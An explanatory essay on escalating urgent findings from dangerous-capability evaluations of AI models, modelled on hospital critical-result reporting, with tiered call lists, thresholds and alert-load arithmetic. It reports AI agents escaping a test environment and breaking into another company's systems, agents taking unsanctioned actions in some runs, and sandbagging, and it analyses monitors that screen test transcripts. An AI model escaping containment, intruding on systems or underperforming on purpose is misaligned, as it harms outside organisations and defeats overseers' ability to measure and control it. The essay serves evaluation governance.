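# Escalating dangerous capability findings during AI evaluations: lessons from critical test results in medicine

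## What an urgent evaluation finding is and how hospitals handle urgent results

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and outside companies, non-profits and government institutes also test them. Testers put most of what they learn in a report. An urgent finding is an evaluation result, or an event during an evaluation, that someone must act on before the report is ready.

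Hospitals face a similar problem. A laboratory sometimes measures a value that means a patient may soon die, while the doctor who ordered the test is busy elsewhere and unaware of it. Doctors call such a value a critical result, and hospitals have had rules for reporting it immediately since the early 1970s. An escalation protocol is a set of written rules of this kind that specifies which findings are urgent, who tells whom, how quickly, and what happens if nobody answers.

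### Evaluations, safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A model's skill counts as a dangerous capability only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An evaluator therefore has to name the harmful outcome and the kind of person who might attempt it, then compare what that person could do with and without the model. The result can depend on the task. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In another, 153 participants did laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-stage task. A high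 score on the written task was therefore only weak evidence that a model would help someone produce a pathogen, although it did show that the model helped people write protocols.

In a typical evaluation, the tester gives the model a set of tasks and some tools, lets it attempt each task several times, and scores the attempts. Testers often remove protections to see the model at its strongest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out whether attackers could misuse them. These conditions make the result more informative, but they also make an accident more likely. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, treats a cyber test as higher-risk when the model can run code or reach tools, credentials or networks, or when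 testers have reduced its safeguards.

Developers evaluate models before release, and many also do so during training and after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own controls. An unreleased model may already be writing code for the developer's staff, so a finding about it can matter as soon as evaluators report it.

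What the developer does with a result depends on its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and how it responds. The non-profit evaluator METR tracks these policies. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first was published in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy, and four more joined them later.

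Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. When METR compared the twelve policies, nine had thresholds. Nine also gave conditions for halting a planned release, and eight for halting development. The dangers that came up most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

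In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR reviewed, the capability level a model reached determined when safeguards had to be in place. A model reached "High" in biology and chemistry if it gave a novice (someone with basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI then needed safeguards before release. A model reached "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without a human, given the right equipment. Safeguards then had to apply during development, even if OpenAI didn't plan to release the model. A result near "High" could therefore reasonably wait for the release decision, but a result at "Critical" could not, because the model was already running.

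Developers set thresholds in different ways and revise them over time. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it considered the science of risk assessment still young, while xAI and the start-up Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, list updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

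A developer can set careful thresholds for how much protection a model needs without deciding who must be told about a test score on a Friday night. The tester may then have no reliable way to reach the person who can act on it.

### Capability results and events during testing

Urgent findings come in two kinds, and they call for different responses.

A capability result shows that the model can do something dangerous, but nothing has happened yet outside the test. Harm would follow only if someone got hold of the model and misused it, or if the developer deployed it with access it should not have. The doubt is mostly about measurement, because the scoring program may have made a mistake or the model may have found the answer instead of working it out. How fast people must act depends on who can access the model in the meantime.

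An event is something dangerous that the model did during testing. In July 2026, for instance, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. An event may be causing harm while the testers are still reading logs, and people outside the company may need a warning to protect themselves. Somebody has to stop the run and keep the evidence before anyone checks whether the model's score was accurate.

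The distinction resembles the one CSIS draws between capability and misalignment, the failure of a model to behave as its developer and users intend. A model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for example if it helps a criminal as asked, and a clumsy model that breaks rules may be unable to do much damage. One run can also produce both kinds of finding. The Hugging Face break-in was a security incident and also evidence of what the models could do against a real target. A protocol that sends capability results to one team and security incidents to another therefore needs a way to handle findings that belong to both.

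### Lundberg's panic values

The medical practice of handling urgent results began with a patient's death. One evening in 1969, an unconscious young man arrived alone at the Los Angeles County–University of Southern California Medical Center. Someone had found him in a downtown hallway. He had a cut on his scalp, so the doctors admitted him to neurosurgery and ordered routine blood and urine tests. The results were normal except for his blood glucose, which was 6 milligrams per 100 millilitres. A healthy fasting level is roughly 70 to 100.

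The laboratory returned the printed results to the ward within two hours of receiving the specimens. The junior doctors were busy with several other seriously ill patients and did not notice the results, and nobody else on the ward passed them on. The next morning an intern saw the result and gave glucose immediately. By then the brain damage was irreversible, and the patient died soon afterwards.

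George Lundberg, the pathologist who then led the hospital's laboratories, built a reporting system in response. *The Origin and Evolution of Critical Laboratory Values* (Lundberg, 2023) describes how the system started with thirteen items, including glucose, potassium, blood oxygen, platelet count and bacteria in the blood or spinal fluid. When a result fell in the dangerous range, the laboratory worker quickly verified it and then telephoned the ward. The worker had to reach a responsible person, rather than leave a message, and that person had to agree to find a physician who could act quickly. The laboratory recorded the times and names.

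Lundberg called the numbers "panic values". Critics objected that good doctors never panic, and "critical values" replaced the term. The trade magazine *Medical Laboratory Observer* published the system in 1972 without peer review, with a coloured chart for the bulletin board. Within weeks, laboratories across the United States had their own versions.

Lundberg's definition of a critical value has two conditions. As he describes them in MLO's *Critical lab values* (2024), a retrospective, the patient's state must be so far from normal that it threatens life unless someone acts quickly, and an appropriate action must exist. Lundberg later proposed a separate class, "vital values", for results that matter just as much but allow more time, such as a smear test that shows cervical cancer or a sputum culture that shows tuberculosis. For AI, the second condition is harder to meet than the first.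 Evaluators can respond to an event by stopping a test run or cutting a network connection, but a capability result may have no response as quick and certain as giving glucose to a patient who lacks it.

Lundberg writes that the system worked, but he relies on his recollection and on how quickly others copied it, and he gives no count of deaths before and after. Later work offers some indirect support. *Critical insights*, a 2026 paper on reporting in a haematology laboratory, cites a study in which 95% of physicians considered urgent alerts valuable and nearly two-thirds of the alerts led to a change in decisions or treatment. These findings are good reason to think the calls give doctors information they can use, but they don't measure lives saved.

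### The federal rule and the Joint Commission requirement

US law made the practice mandatory. Under section 493.1291(g) of the current federal regulations (eCFR, the government's online edition), a laboratory must "immediately alert" the person or entity that requested a test when the result indicates an imminently life-threatening condition. If someone else is responsible for using the result, the laboratory must alert that person too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), alerting either one was enough. Neither version defines "immediately" in minutes.

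Under guidance for federal inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2025), laboratories should also record the date, the time, the result, and the person who received it. According to the same guidance, the laboratory's responsibility under the federal rules ends once the authorised person, and anyone else responsible for using the result, has received it. Treating the patient is then the hospital's responsibility.

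Hospitals answer to a second body, the Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits them. Its requirement on critical results, in Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), took effect in its present form in January 2026 as goal NPG.01.02.01. The goal is that the hospital reports critical results of tests and diagnostic procedures on a timely basis, and two numbered elements spell it out. Under element 1 the hospital must develop written procedures and put them into practice. They must cover:

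- what counts as a critical result, whether it comes from a test or from a diagnostic procedure;
- who reports such a result, and who must receive it;
- the acceptable length of time between the availability of a result and its reporting.

Element 2 requires the hospital to evaluate how timely its reporting is.

The full requirement does not list tests, set a time limit or mention read-back, in which the recipient repeats the message and the sender confirms or corrects it. These omissions look deliberate, because the neighbouring goal on patient identification is specific. It requires staff to use at least two identifiers and does not allow a room number to be one of them. The companion goal for laboratories is just as general. The Joint Commission's plain-language *2026 Laboratory National Patient Safety Goals* (2026) summarises it as getting important results to the right staff person on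 time.

Hospitals decide the remaining details themselves. Under Stanford Health Care's *Critical Values* policy, for example, the laboratory calls a licensed provider as soon as it has completed and verified a listed value, and the person who takes the call must read it back. Lundberg always held that each institution should draw up its own list, and he says hospitals still differ mainly in the level at which they "push the 'Panic button'". *Visualization of Critical Limits and Critical Values Facilitates Interpretation*, a 2025 survey of lists at major US medical centres, traces published comparisons back to 1990, with annual summaries from 1992 onward, so a hospital can check whether its limits are unusual.

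The critical-result goal covers what a test reveals about a patient. The Joint Commission has separate requirements for failures in the hospital's own work, including procedures for responding to system failures and a thorough analysis after a "sentinel event", its term for the most serious kind of patient safety event. A capability result resembles a patient's test result, while an event during testing, such as a model attacking someone's servers, resembles a failure in the hospital's own work. Medicine's experience with critical results is therefore a closer guide to reporting a dangerous score than to handling such an event.

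### Seven timestamps between a test and its consequences

Lundberg's group also redefined the laboratory test as a loop of nine steps, from one person's decision to order the test, through collection, analysis and reporting, to interpretation and action. Under this definition, a test failed if any step failed, even if the analysis itself was perfect. For urgent findings, the later part of the loop divides into seven moments that an organisation can record.

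| Timestamp | In a hospital | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test done | The analyser finishes its measurement | The last run ends |
| Result available | The value appears in the laboratory's system | The scores appear in a log or on a dashboard |
| Result recognised | Someone sees that the value is critical | Someone connects the score, or the model's behaviour, with danger |
| Message sent | The laboratory calls the ward | The finder contacts a person with authority to act |
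| Message understood | The recipient reads the value back correctly | The recipient can restate what the model did and how sure the testers are |
| Action taken | A physician treats the patient | Someone stops the run, cuts access or restricts the model |
| Outsiders told | Seldom needed, except for cases such as a notifiable infection | The developer informs a government, an affected organisation or another developer |

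An event can reach the third moment before the first, if somebody sees the model misbehave while the test is still running.

The start and end points of a measured interval determine which delays an organisation will notice. Lundberg's laboratories measured turnaround from a specimen's arrival to when the result was available somewhere in the laboratory, because they could not control the rest. The 1969 case was a success by that measure, since the results were on the ward in two hours. The fatal delay fell between availability and recognition, which the laboratories' measure did not cover. The Joint Commission's interval runs from availability to reporting, so it includes that gap but excludes treatment.

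Recognizing an urgent result takes some work even in medicine. According to *Management of postanalytical processes in the clinical laboratory according to ISO 15189:2012*, a guide to the international standard for medical laboratories, staff must first verify that the test ran under proper conditions, including calibration and controls, and look at the patient's earlier results. An AI tester has similar checks to make, but there is no healthy range for a model and often no earlier result from the same one.

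An invented case illustrates the difficulties. An automated evaluation of an unreleased model finishes at 18:00 on a Friday. The model has passed a capability threshold in 3 of its 10 runs. The scores go into a log that no one is watching, and a contractor opens it at 21:00 and notices the result.

The test ended and its result became available at 18:00, and a person recognized the finding at 21:00. The other four entries are blank. If the developer starts timing when a person notices the result, the record will omit the first three hours. So far this is a capability result, but the logs might still contain evidence that the model also did something outside the test.

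A model that truly succeeds 30% of the time would fail a single run seven times in ten, so a tester who had run the task once would probably have seen nothing. A low rate is not reassuring either. Cyber Daily reported that in the AISI incident of July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The contractor cannot settle the true rate at 21:00, so whether 3 in 10 is enough to phone someone at home depends on what the developer wrote down beforehand.

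## Deciding in advance which findings are urgent

Hospitals decide which results are urgent before any result arrives. Laboratory staff and doctors agree on a list of critical results, and technologists check each new result against it. Many hospitals also divide the list into levels of urgency. A bulging aorta and a suspicious spot on a mammogram both matter, but only the aorta justifies waking someone at night.

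### Red, orange and yellow

One colour scheme for these levels came from Massachusetts. The state's hospital association and the Massachusetts Coalition for the Prevention of Medical Errors started work on critical results in May 2003, and Hanna and others published the consensus recommendations in 2005. *Critical Test Result Recall Supporting System (CTR RSS) Improves Follow-Up* summarises the recommendations as applying to laboratory, cardiology, radiology and other diagnostic tests, and as covering both what belongs on the list and who must receive a result. David Polanik, who managed risk at Marlborough Hospital, explained in Relias Media's *Patient Safety Alert* that red meant dangerous and yellow meant that nobody had to act within the hour. His hospital kept its list as short as it could, at 15 to 20 laboratory values and about 10 radiology findings, because staff would be ringing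 nurses "in the wee hours of the morning".

Hospitals attach a time limit to each colour. *Critical Results Notification* (2024), a microbiology procedure for a group of Rhode Island hospitals, allows less than an hour for red, six to eight hours for orange and one to three days for yellow. The radiology department at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston based its policy partly on the Massachusetts recommendations (Anthony, Prevedello and colleagues, 2011, *Impact of a 4-year quality improvement initiative to improve communication*). Radiology Business' *Fail-safe* gives the department's definitions. A red finding may threaten life immediately. An orange finding could cause death or serious harm unless treated urgently. A yellow finding could do the same if left untreated, but is less urgent.

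The American College of Radiology has a similar scheme that uses numbers instead of colours. *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026) describes its three categories, which call for communication within minutes, hours or days. An insurer's guide, NORCAL Group's *Develop a process for communicating results based on criticality*, gives an example of each: a twisted testicle, pneumonia, and a probable cancer that poses no acute danger. Two other radiology lists, Southeast Hospital's *Critical Results* and *MCP 574.1 Attachment C*, use the Massachusetts colours but set their own time limits.

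| List | Red | Orange | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island microbiology (*Critical Results Notification*) | Under 1 hour | 6–8 hours | 1–3 days |
| Brigham and Women's radiology (Radiology Business) | Under 1 hour | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Southeast Hospital radiology | 1 hour | 8 hours | 3 days |
| *MCP 574.1 Attachment C* | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 days |

All four lists set a one-hour limit for red results. The limit for orange results ranges from three to eight hours. The Rhode Island laboratory has an orange level but assigns no results to it, so two levels are evidently enough for some kinds of test.

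The conditions attached to an entry matter as much as its colour. In Rhode Island a positive blood culture is red if it is the first, if it shows a different organism, or if the culture is still positive after seven days, but not if it is a routine repeat. A radiologist at Southeast Hospital treats a listed condition as critical only if the patient almost certainly has it and the doctor who ordered the scan may well not know. An AI developer could adopt the rule about what the recipient already knows, because testers run the same evaluation on many successive versions of a model and would otherwise make the same call about each one. Requiring near certainty would be a mistake, because testers rarely have it when they first see a result.

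Luciano Prevedello, a radiologist at Brigham and Women's, told Radiology Business that colleagues in the reading room often wondered aloud whether a result was critical, and he thought staff could not follow a policy without strict definitions. Even with definitions, people sort findings differently. McCoubrie cites a study in which readers using the College's three categories disagreed about 19% of the time, although they were trained specialists with long lists of examples. AI evaluators have far fewer worked examples, so they will probably disagree more.

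### How hospitals choose the cut-off

For a laboratory value, somebody also has to choose the number at which a result becomes critical. Paul Valenstein, a pathologist who co-authored a College of American Pathologists study of critical-value calls, used potassium to show how uncertain that choice can be. Too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart. He told Paxton (2008), in *Good news on critical values, says Q-Probes audit*, that in the largest hospital his group served, 4% of patients with a potassium of 6.2 died within 24 hours, compared with 1% of patients with a potassium of 5. The median laboratory called a result critical above 6.2, but a tenth of laboratories had set the threshold at 6 or lower, and another tenth at 6.5 or higher.

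So out of 100 patients at the median cut-off, about 96 will be alive the next day. The four deaths are three more than would be expected at a potassium of 5, but some of these extra deaths may be due to whatever raised the patients' potassium, and a phone call won't prevent those. These figures don't establish 6.2 as the right cut-off. A hospital that lowers it to 6 will catch some patients earlier but interrupt its doctors more often, so the choice depends on how it weighs earlier detection against more interruptions.

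Few hospitals work out their cut-offs even that far. Valenstein said medical staffs often copied nearby hospitals, and that nobody calculated the risk at a given cut-off. In 89% of the hospital laboratories in his study, the medical staff had approved the list. At the other 11%, the cut-offs were in the computer and the participants didn't know who had authorised them. *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management* describes a pathology department at Thailand's Siriraj Hospital that sets its limits by discussion with clinicians every one to two years, because there is no agreed standard. The UK's Royal College of Pathologists also leaves the criteria to each laboratory, in consultation with the doctors it serves. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* reports that the thresholds and units for troponin, a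 protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, varied too much across American hospitals' bedside-testing lists to be analysed.

AI developers are in a worse position to set a cut-off than any of these hospitals. A hospital that wants to know how dangerous a potassium of 6.2 is can check how many of its own patients with that result died. Developers have no similar way to link a score on a biology test to the number of attacks that follow, since the data would exist only if attacks had happened. They have to base the cut-off on an argument about how harm would occur. A developer can at least write that argument down, along with a review date and the name of whoever approved the cut-off, which would put it ahead of the 11%.

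### Triggers in developers' safety frameworks

Developers' closest equivalent to a call list is in their safety frameworks, although these were not designed for that purpose. A framework can specify a capability threshold, a lower score that warns the threshold is near, or a kind of behaviour.

Capability thresholds tend to rely on words that somebody must interpret. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels in biology, for example, depend on what counts as *meaningful* help and as a *highly dangerous* threat. Anthropic's updated thresholds cover, among other things, the ability to automate AI research, which no single score can establish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first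 with 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because a threshold depended on a word like "severe" with no measurable condition. Most also made no firm commitment on large decisions such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider".

These grades are for policy documents, which developers have kept revising, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a tester who has to decide tonight whether to call someone must rely on the document, and the word "severe" gives them little guidance.

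Developers can set measurable thresholds. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, puts a model in a higher cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A tester can calculate whether a model meets this threshold, but only after someone has used their judgement to choose the challenges, estimate the human time and decide that the model has had a fair chance to show what it can do. Chance also affects the result. A model that solves such a challenge in 3 of 10 attempts scores below the threshold, but ten attempts are too few to rule out a true success rate above 50%.

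A warning score is meant to give the developer time to act, by showing that a model has a weaker ability that should appear before the dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks discussed such a safety buffer, and that OpenAI's relied on one implicitly. The score is easy to read, but the size of the buffer is a guess. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that a model might cross the whole buffer between two tests, or gain both abilities at once. METR's template partly addresses the first problem by repeating light tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools or new teams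 of users. Even then, the warning is of no use if the developer doesn't hear about it until the report arrives three weeks later.

Behaviour is the easiest trigger to write down because evaluators can check the logs to see whether a model connected to an address outside the test network or used a password that nobody issued to it. Yet most of the twelve frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks, and scored close to zero on finding unforeseen risks. OpenAI's planned severity triggers may fill part of this gap.

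| Trigger | What a tester can measure | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in words, such as "meaningful help to a novice" | How people perform with and without the model | Whether the difference is meaningful |
| Threshold with a number, such as 50% of eight-hour cyber tasks | The success rate | Whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
| Warning score | The distance from the threshold | Whether that distance leaves enough time to act |
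| Behaviour, such as leaving the test network | The entry in the log | What the model was doing and whether it could do harm |

A call list could start with the last column. If a tester can't make the judgement alone, the entry should name who makes it, and the tester should call that person when the measurable part is positive. Similarly, a lab technologist phones about a potassium of 6.3 without deciding whether the patient is dying.

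### Low scores

A normal potassium result is decent evidence that a patient's potassium is normal, but a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability. The score depends on elicitation, the work that testers put into getting the model to perform at its best. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from early 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common memory flaw) in a security benchmark. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

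Evaluators can also miss a capability if they run a test too few times, even with perfect elicitation. A model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show what a model is at least able to do, but never what it cannot do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, is more hopeful. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) holds that if a model doesn't help people carry out a well-simulated attack, this can show that the risk is low enough. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree when the risk is misuse by criminals. They accept that a negative result could mean something if the evaluators are better than the attackers at getting work out of the model, but they doubt that current evaluators are. They also think the argument fails for a model acting on its own, which might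 use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

Testers can't phone a manager about every low score. A low score belongs on the list of urgent findings when the tester has a specific reason to distrust it and someone is about to rely on it. The reason might be that the tools crashed in half the runs, or that the model refused the tasks instead of trying and failing. If the developer plans to release the model on Monday because of that score, the finding is urgent, even though the score looks reassuring.

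### Confirming first or reporting first

Many laboratories routinely test a critical sample twice before calling anyone, because instruments sometimes give wrong results. *Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals* reports that 91.3% of surveyed staff in Kuwait said they retested critical values before verifying them.

Specialist opinion has moved against repeating a test before reporting a critical result. Peter Perrotta and Christopher Lehman wrote in CAP Today, the College of American Pathologists' magazine, that no American regulation requires a retest and that modern analysers are precise enough to make most retests unnecessary. They cited a 2014 study of repeat testing in 86 laboratories, which Lehman had led. They were concerned that a retest may only delay the report, and that delay can harm patients. Croatia's national recommendations,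 *Post-analytical laboratory work*, also advise against retesting, because a second test makes the result only slightly more reliable. *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* reports that 13 of 2,514 critical results at a South African hospital over six months were spurious. At that rate, a laboratory that waits for a second test delays about 190 real warnings for each false one it catches.

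Laboratories still check a result before they call. *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* describes the process at Bellvitge hospital in Spain, where the computer flags the value, staff rule out an analytical error, and a technician then notifies the ward. But Frank Schneider, another co-author of Valenstein's study, told Paxton that if verification takes 15 minutes, it makes more sense to call right away. About half of the laboratories in the study phoned before releasing the result from their computer system, and they reached caregivers a little faster. Perrotta and Lehman would verify first, and they advise against releasing anything as a "preliminary critical value" because doctors may act on the number despite the label.

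The argument is different for AI, partly because repeating an evaluation is not like repeating a medical test. If a second potassium test comes back normal, the first was probably wrong, but if a model writes a working exploit and then fails on a rerun, the first exploit still works. Further runs help estimate how often the model succeeds, but they can't invalidate a success that a person has examined and found genuine. Reading the transcript is therefore the better check, and it usually takes less time than rerunning the evaluation.

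The danger in acting on a preliminary result is also smaller. A doctor who treats a high potassium result that isn't real may hurt the patient, while a developer who suspends a test run or restricts access to an unreleased model for a weekend loses some computing time and inconveniences some engineers. So it makes sense for a tester to report a capability result provisionally while reruns continue, provided that the tester says what the model did, in how many runs, and whether anyone has read the transcripts, and asks only for steps that the developer can reverse. An event needs no rerun before it is reported. If a model may have broken into someone's server, repeating the run could cause a second break-in.

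A serious objection to reporting first is that an automated monitor of AI test runs may be much less reliable than a medical laboratory. Laboratories can report first because about 99.5% of their critical results are sound measurements, judging by the South African figures.

### The alarm load

Suppose a developer must screen 141,006 evaluation runs, the number that one review covered in 2026, and that 6 of them contain something a person must act on. Suppose also that an automated monitor reads every transcript, catches 90% of the real cases, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless runs, which would be respectable performance.

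The monitor will catch about 5 of the 6 real cases (0.9 × 6). It will also flag 1% of the 141,000 harmless runs, which makes 1,410 false alerts, so less than 0.4% of all alerts will be real cases. Reviewing every alert would take about 70 hours at three minutes each, and a transcript of an agent at work can take far longer than three minutes. Even a decent monitor has this problem, because real cases are so rare that a small error rate on the harmless runs produces far more false alerts than real ones.

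A second screening stage removes most of the false alerts. In this stage, another program or a trained reader checks only the flagged runs, more slowly and carefully. With the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, this leaves about 14 false alerts and an average of 4.9 real cases. About one alert in four is then real, and a person on call could reasonably answer all of them. But the two stages together catch only 81% of real cases, compared with 90% for the first stage alone.

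The developer can win back most of that loss by making the first stage more sensitive. Here are the same 6 cases under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Real cases caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage (90% caught, 1% false alarms) | 5.4 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| Two stages, each 90% and 1% | 4.9 | 14 | 26% |
| Sensitive first stage (99% and 5%), then 90% and 1% | 5.3 | 71 | 7% |
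| Two stages that share blind spots (second stage passes 20% of false alerts) | 4.9 | 282 | 1.7% |

The last row shows why the arithmetic needs caution. Multiplying the error rates assumes that the second stage errs independently of the first. Two language models reading the same transcript may well misclassify the same harmless oddity, which would remove much of the benefit of adding a second stage. A second stage that uses different evidence, such as network logs, should do better.

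Developers already use a sequence like this for capability results. The Frontier Model Forum describes how they can start with quick automated benchmarks and move to slower work with human experts when a model nears a threshold. The second stage takes time, though, and an alert about a run still in progress may need a faster response. In that case, the developer could have the first stage pause the run automatically and leave the phone call until the second stage.

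### What too many alerts do to people

Without such a filter, hospital staff can receive more alerts than they can easily manage. One large hospital produced 53,639 critical value reports in 2023, or about 147 a day, spread across many departments, according to *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports*. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues, 2011) describes focus groups with 44 staff at two medical centres for American veterans, where the barrier mentioned most often was the number of alerts. One primary care provider reported 60 to 70 a day at two to three minutes each, or two to three and a half hours in total. Another had counted 150 on a fairly ordinary day. Many of the alerts were unrelated to abnormal results. Some, for example, were about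 whether another department had reached a patient.

Radiology's levels can produce the same problem if hospitals apply them literally. In the study that McCoubrie cites, 33% of all reports and 46% of emergency reports contained a finding in one of the American College of Radiology's three categories. Anthony and colleagues, using Brigham and Women's own definitions, counted critical results in 9.6% of the reports they reviewed. The two studies also covered different patients, so the definitions may explain only part of the gap. McCoubrie also warns that once a hospital flags some reports, doctors may stop reading the others, including normal ones that contain important advice.

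Schneider told Paxton, "if you shout for help 20 times, someone might not show up time 21." This evidence is mostly clinicians' reports and reviewers' warnings, and it doesn't measure how many urgent results people miss because of a given number of alerts. In a separate survey by the same College, however, 87% of doctors were satisfied with how their laboratory called critical values. They seem to mind the calls that give them no new information, such as a call about high glucose in a diabetic patient whose glucose is always high.

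Brigham and Women's once paged the referring doctor for red, orange and yellow findings alike, according to Health Imaging's *RSNA*. To match the interruption to the urgency, the department later sent yellow findings by email and kept them on the radiologist's list until the doctor acknowledged them. An AI developer could also email yellow findings and track them until they are acknowledged, and telephone only about red and orange ones.

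### The Friday-night finding

A list for AI evaluations might then look like this:

- **Red:** an event that may be affecting anyone outside the test, or a capability so dangerous that the framework requires safeguards while the model is still in development.
- **Orange:** an apparent crossing of any other capability threshold, by a model that staff or testers can still use.
- **Yellow:** a warning score below a threshold, or a doubtful low score that someone will rely on in the coming days.

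The contractor who opened the log at 21:00 on Friday sees that a model passed a threshold in 3 of 10 runs. The contractor can choose the colour quickly by reading the three successful transcripts, which look genuine, and searching the network log for connections outside the test environment. If there are none, and the framework requires safeguards for this threshold only before release, the finding is orange. If the contractor can't access the network log, the finding should count as red until somebody with access has checked it.

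An orange finding still requires a call that night. The scores became available at 18:00, so under the Rhode Island limits someone with authority must hear about the finding by 02:00. Brigham and Women's three-hour limit expired at 21:00, just as the contractor was opening the log.

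## Choosing who inside the company must be told

The contractor has an orange finding and must call somebody that night. The strongest medical evidence suggests that telling more people can make follow-up less likely, even though it might seem safer in case one of them misses the message.

### The Houston alerts

Between November 2007 and June 2008, Hardeep Singh and colleagues tracked urgent imaging results for outpatients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The study covered one hospital in Houston and its five clinics, according to AuntMinnie's *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored, study shows*. Of 123,638 imaging tests, 1,196 (just under 1%) produced an alert in the electronic record. The researchers counted an alert as acknowledged if a clinician opened it within two weeks. They then read the patients' records and contacted clinicians to find out whether anyone had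 acted within four weeks, for example by ordering another test.

Clinicians left 217 of the alerts (18.1%) unopened, and 92 alerts (7.7%) led to no timely follow-up. Nearly all of those 92 patients needed further tests or treatment, and AuntMinnie reported that 11 had cancer. Opening an alert made little difference. Timely follow-up was missing for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Because clinicians opened most alerts, about 71 of the 92 that led to no timely follow-up had been opened.

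The number of recipients mattered more. When the system alerted more than one clinician, the odds that nobody followed up in time were 1.99 times as high as with a single recipient. When the radiologist also spoke to the clinician, the odds were 0.12 times as high as without a conversation. If clinicians would otherwise fail to follow up in time on 7.7% of results, an odds ratio of 1.99 would raise that to about 14%, and a ratio of 0.12 would cut it to about 1%.

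These are associations at one site, and the alerts were not assigned at random. Some alerts may have gone to two clinicians because the patient's care was already split between them, and split care could itself cause missed follow-up. Radiologists probably phone about the most worrying results, which doctors would be more likely to act on anyway. The 95% confidence interval for extra recipients runs from 1.06 to 3.48, so the true effect could be very small. The interval for a conversation, 0.04 to 0.38, is much further from no effect. The study also measured follow-up in weeks, so the test results it covered are more like yellow findings than red ones.

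Even so, an AI developer has reason to distrust a message to a group channel, because each reader can assume that another will deal with it. American Medical News (2009) reported that the researchers wanted hospitals to make clear who is responsible for follow-up and to keep important alerts on the screen until a physician acts. Singh didn't blame the electronic record, which he considered far better than what came before, and told the newspaper that the remaining task was "to go from 92% to 100%."

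### Who is responsible for a result

Hospitals often find it hard to say who is responsible for a result. A radiologist may give a quick preliminary reading at night, and a senior colleague may correct it after the patient has gone home. A scan for one problem may reveal another. *The FIND Program*, a paper on such incidental findings, estimates that they turn up in up to a third of imaging studies, depending on the type of scan. An emergency doctor who ordered the scan will probably no longer be treating the patient when the follow-up is due.

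Clinicians interviewed for *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* described no consistent rule for whether the ordering clinician, the radiologist or the family doctor was responsible for a test result. They were also unsure when that responsibility ended, for example whether an emergency doctor had done enough by sending the result to the family doctor. The Joint Commission names this ambiguity as one cause of missed follow-up. It cites a systematic review in which the share of results without follow-up ranged from 6.8% to 62% for laboratory tests and from 1.0% to 35.7% for radiology. Ranges this wide suggest the studies measured different things in different places, so their results can't be usefully averaged.

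New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner (HDC), who investigates patients' complaints, says in *Communication and Test Results* that the clinician who ordered a test should make sure somebody reviews the result, informs the patient and takes any necessary action. A doctor who goes off duty before the result arrives should tell the incoming doctor that it is outstanding, then check it on returning to work. HDC also warns about copying in several clinicians, because a family doctor may receive a result without knowing why the test was ordered. Each recipient needs to know who is responsible for acting on the result.

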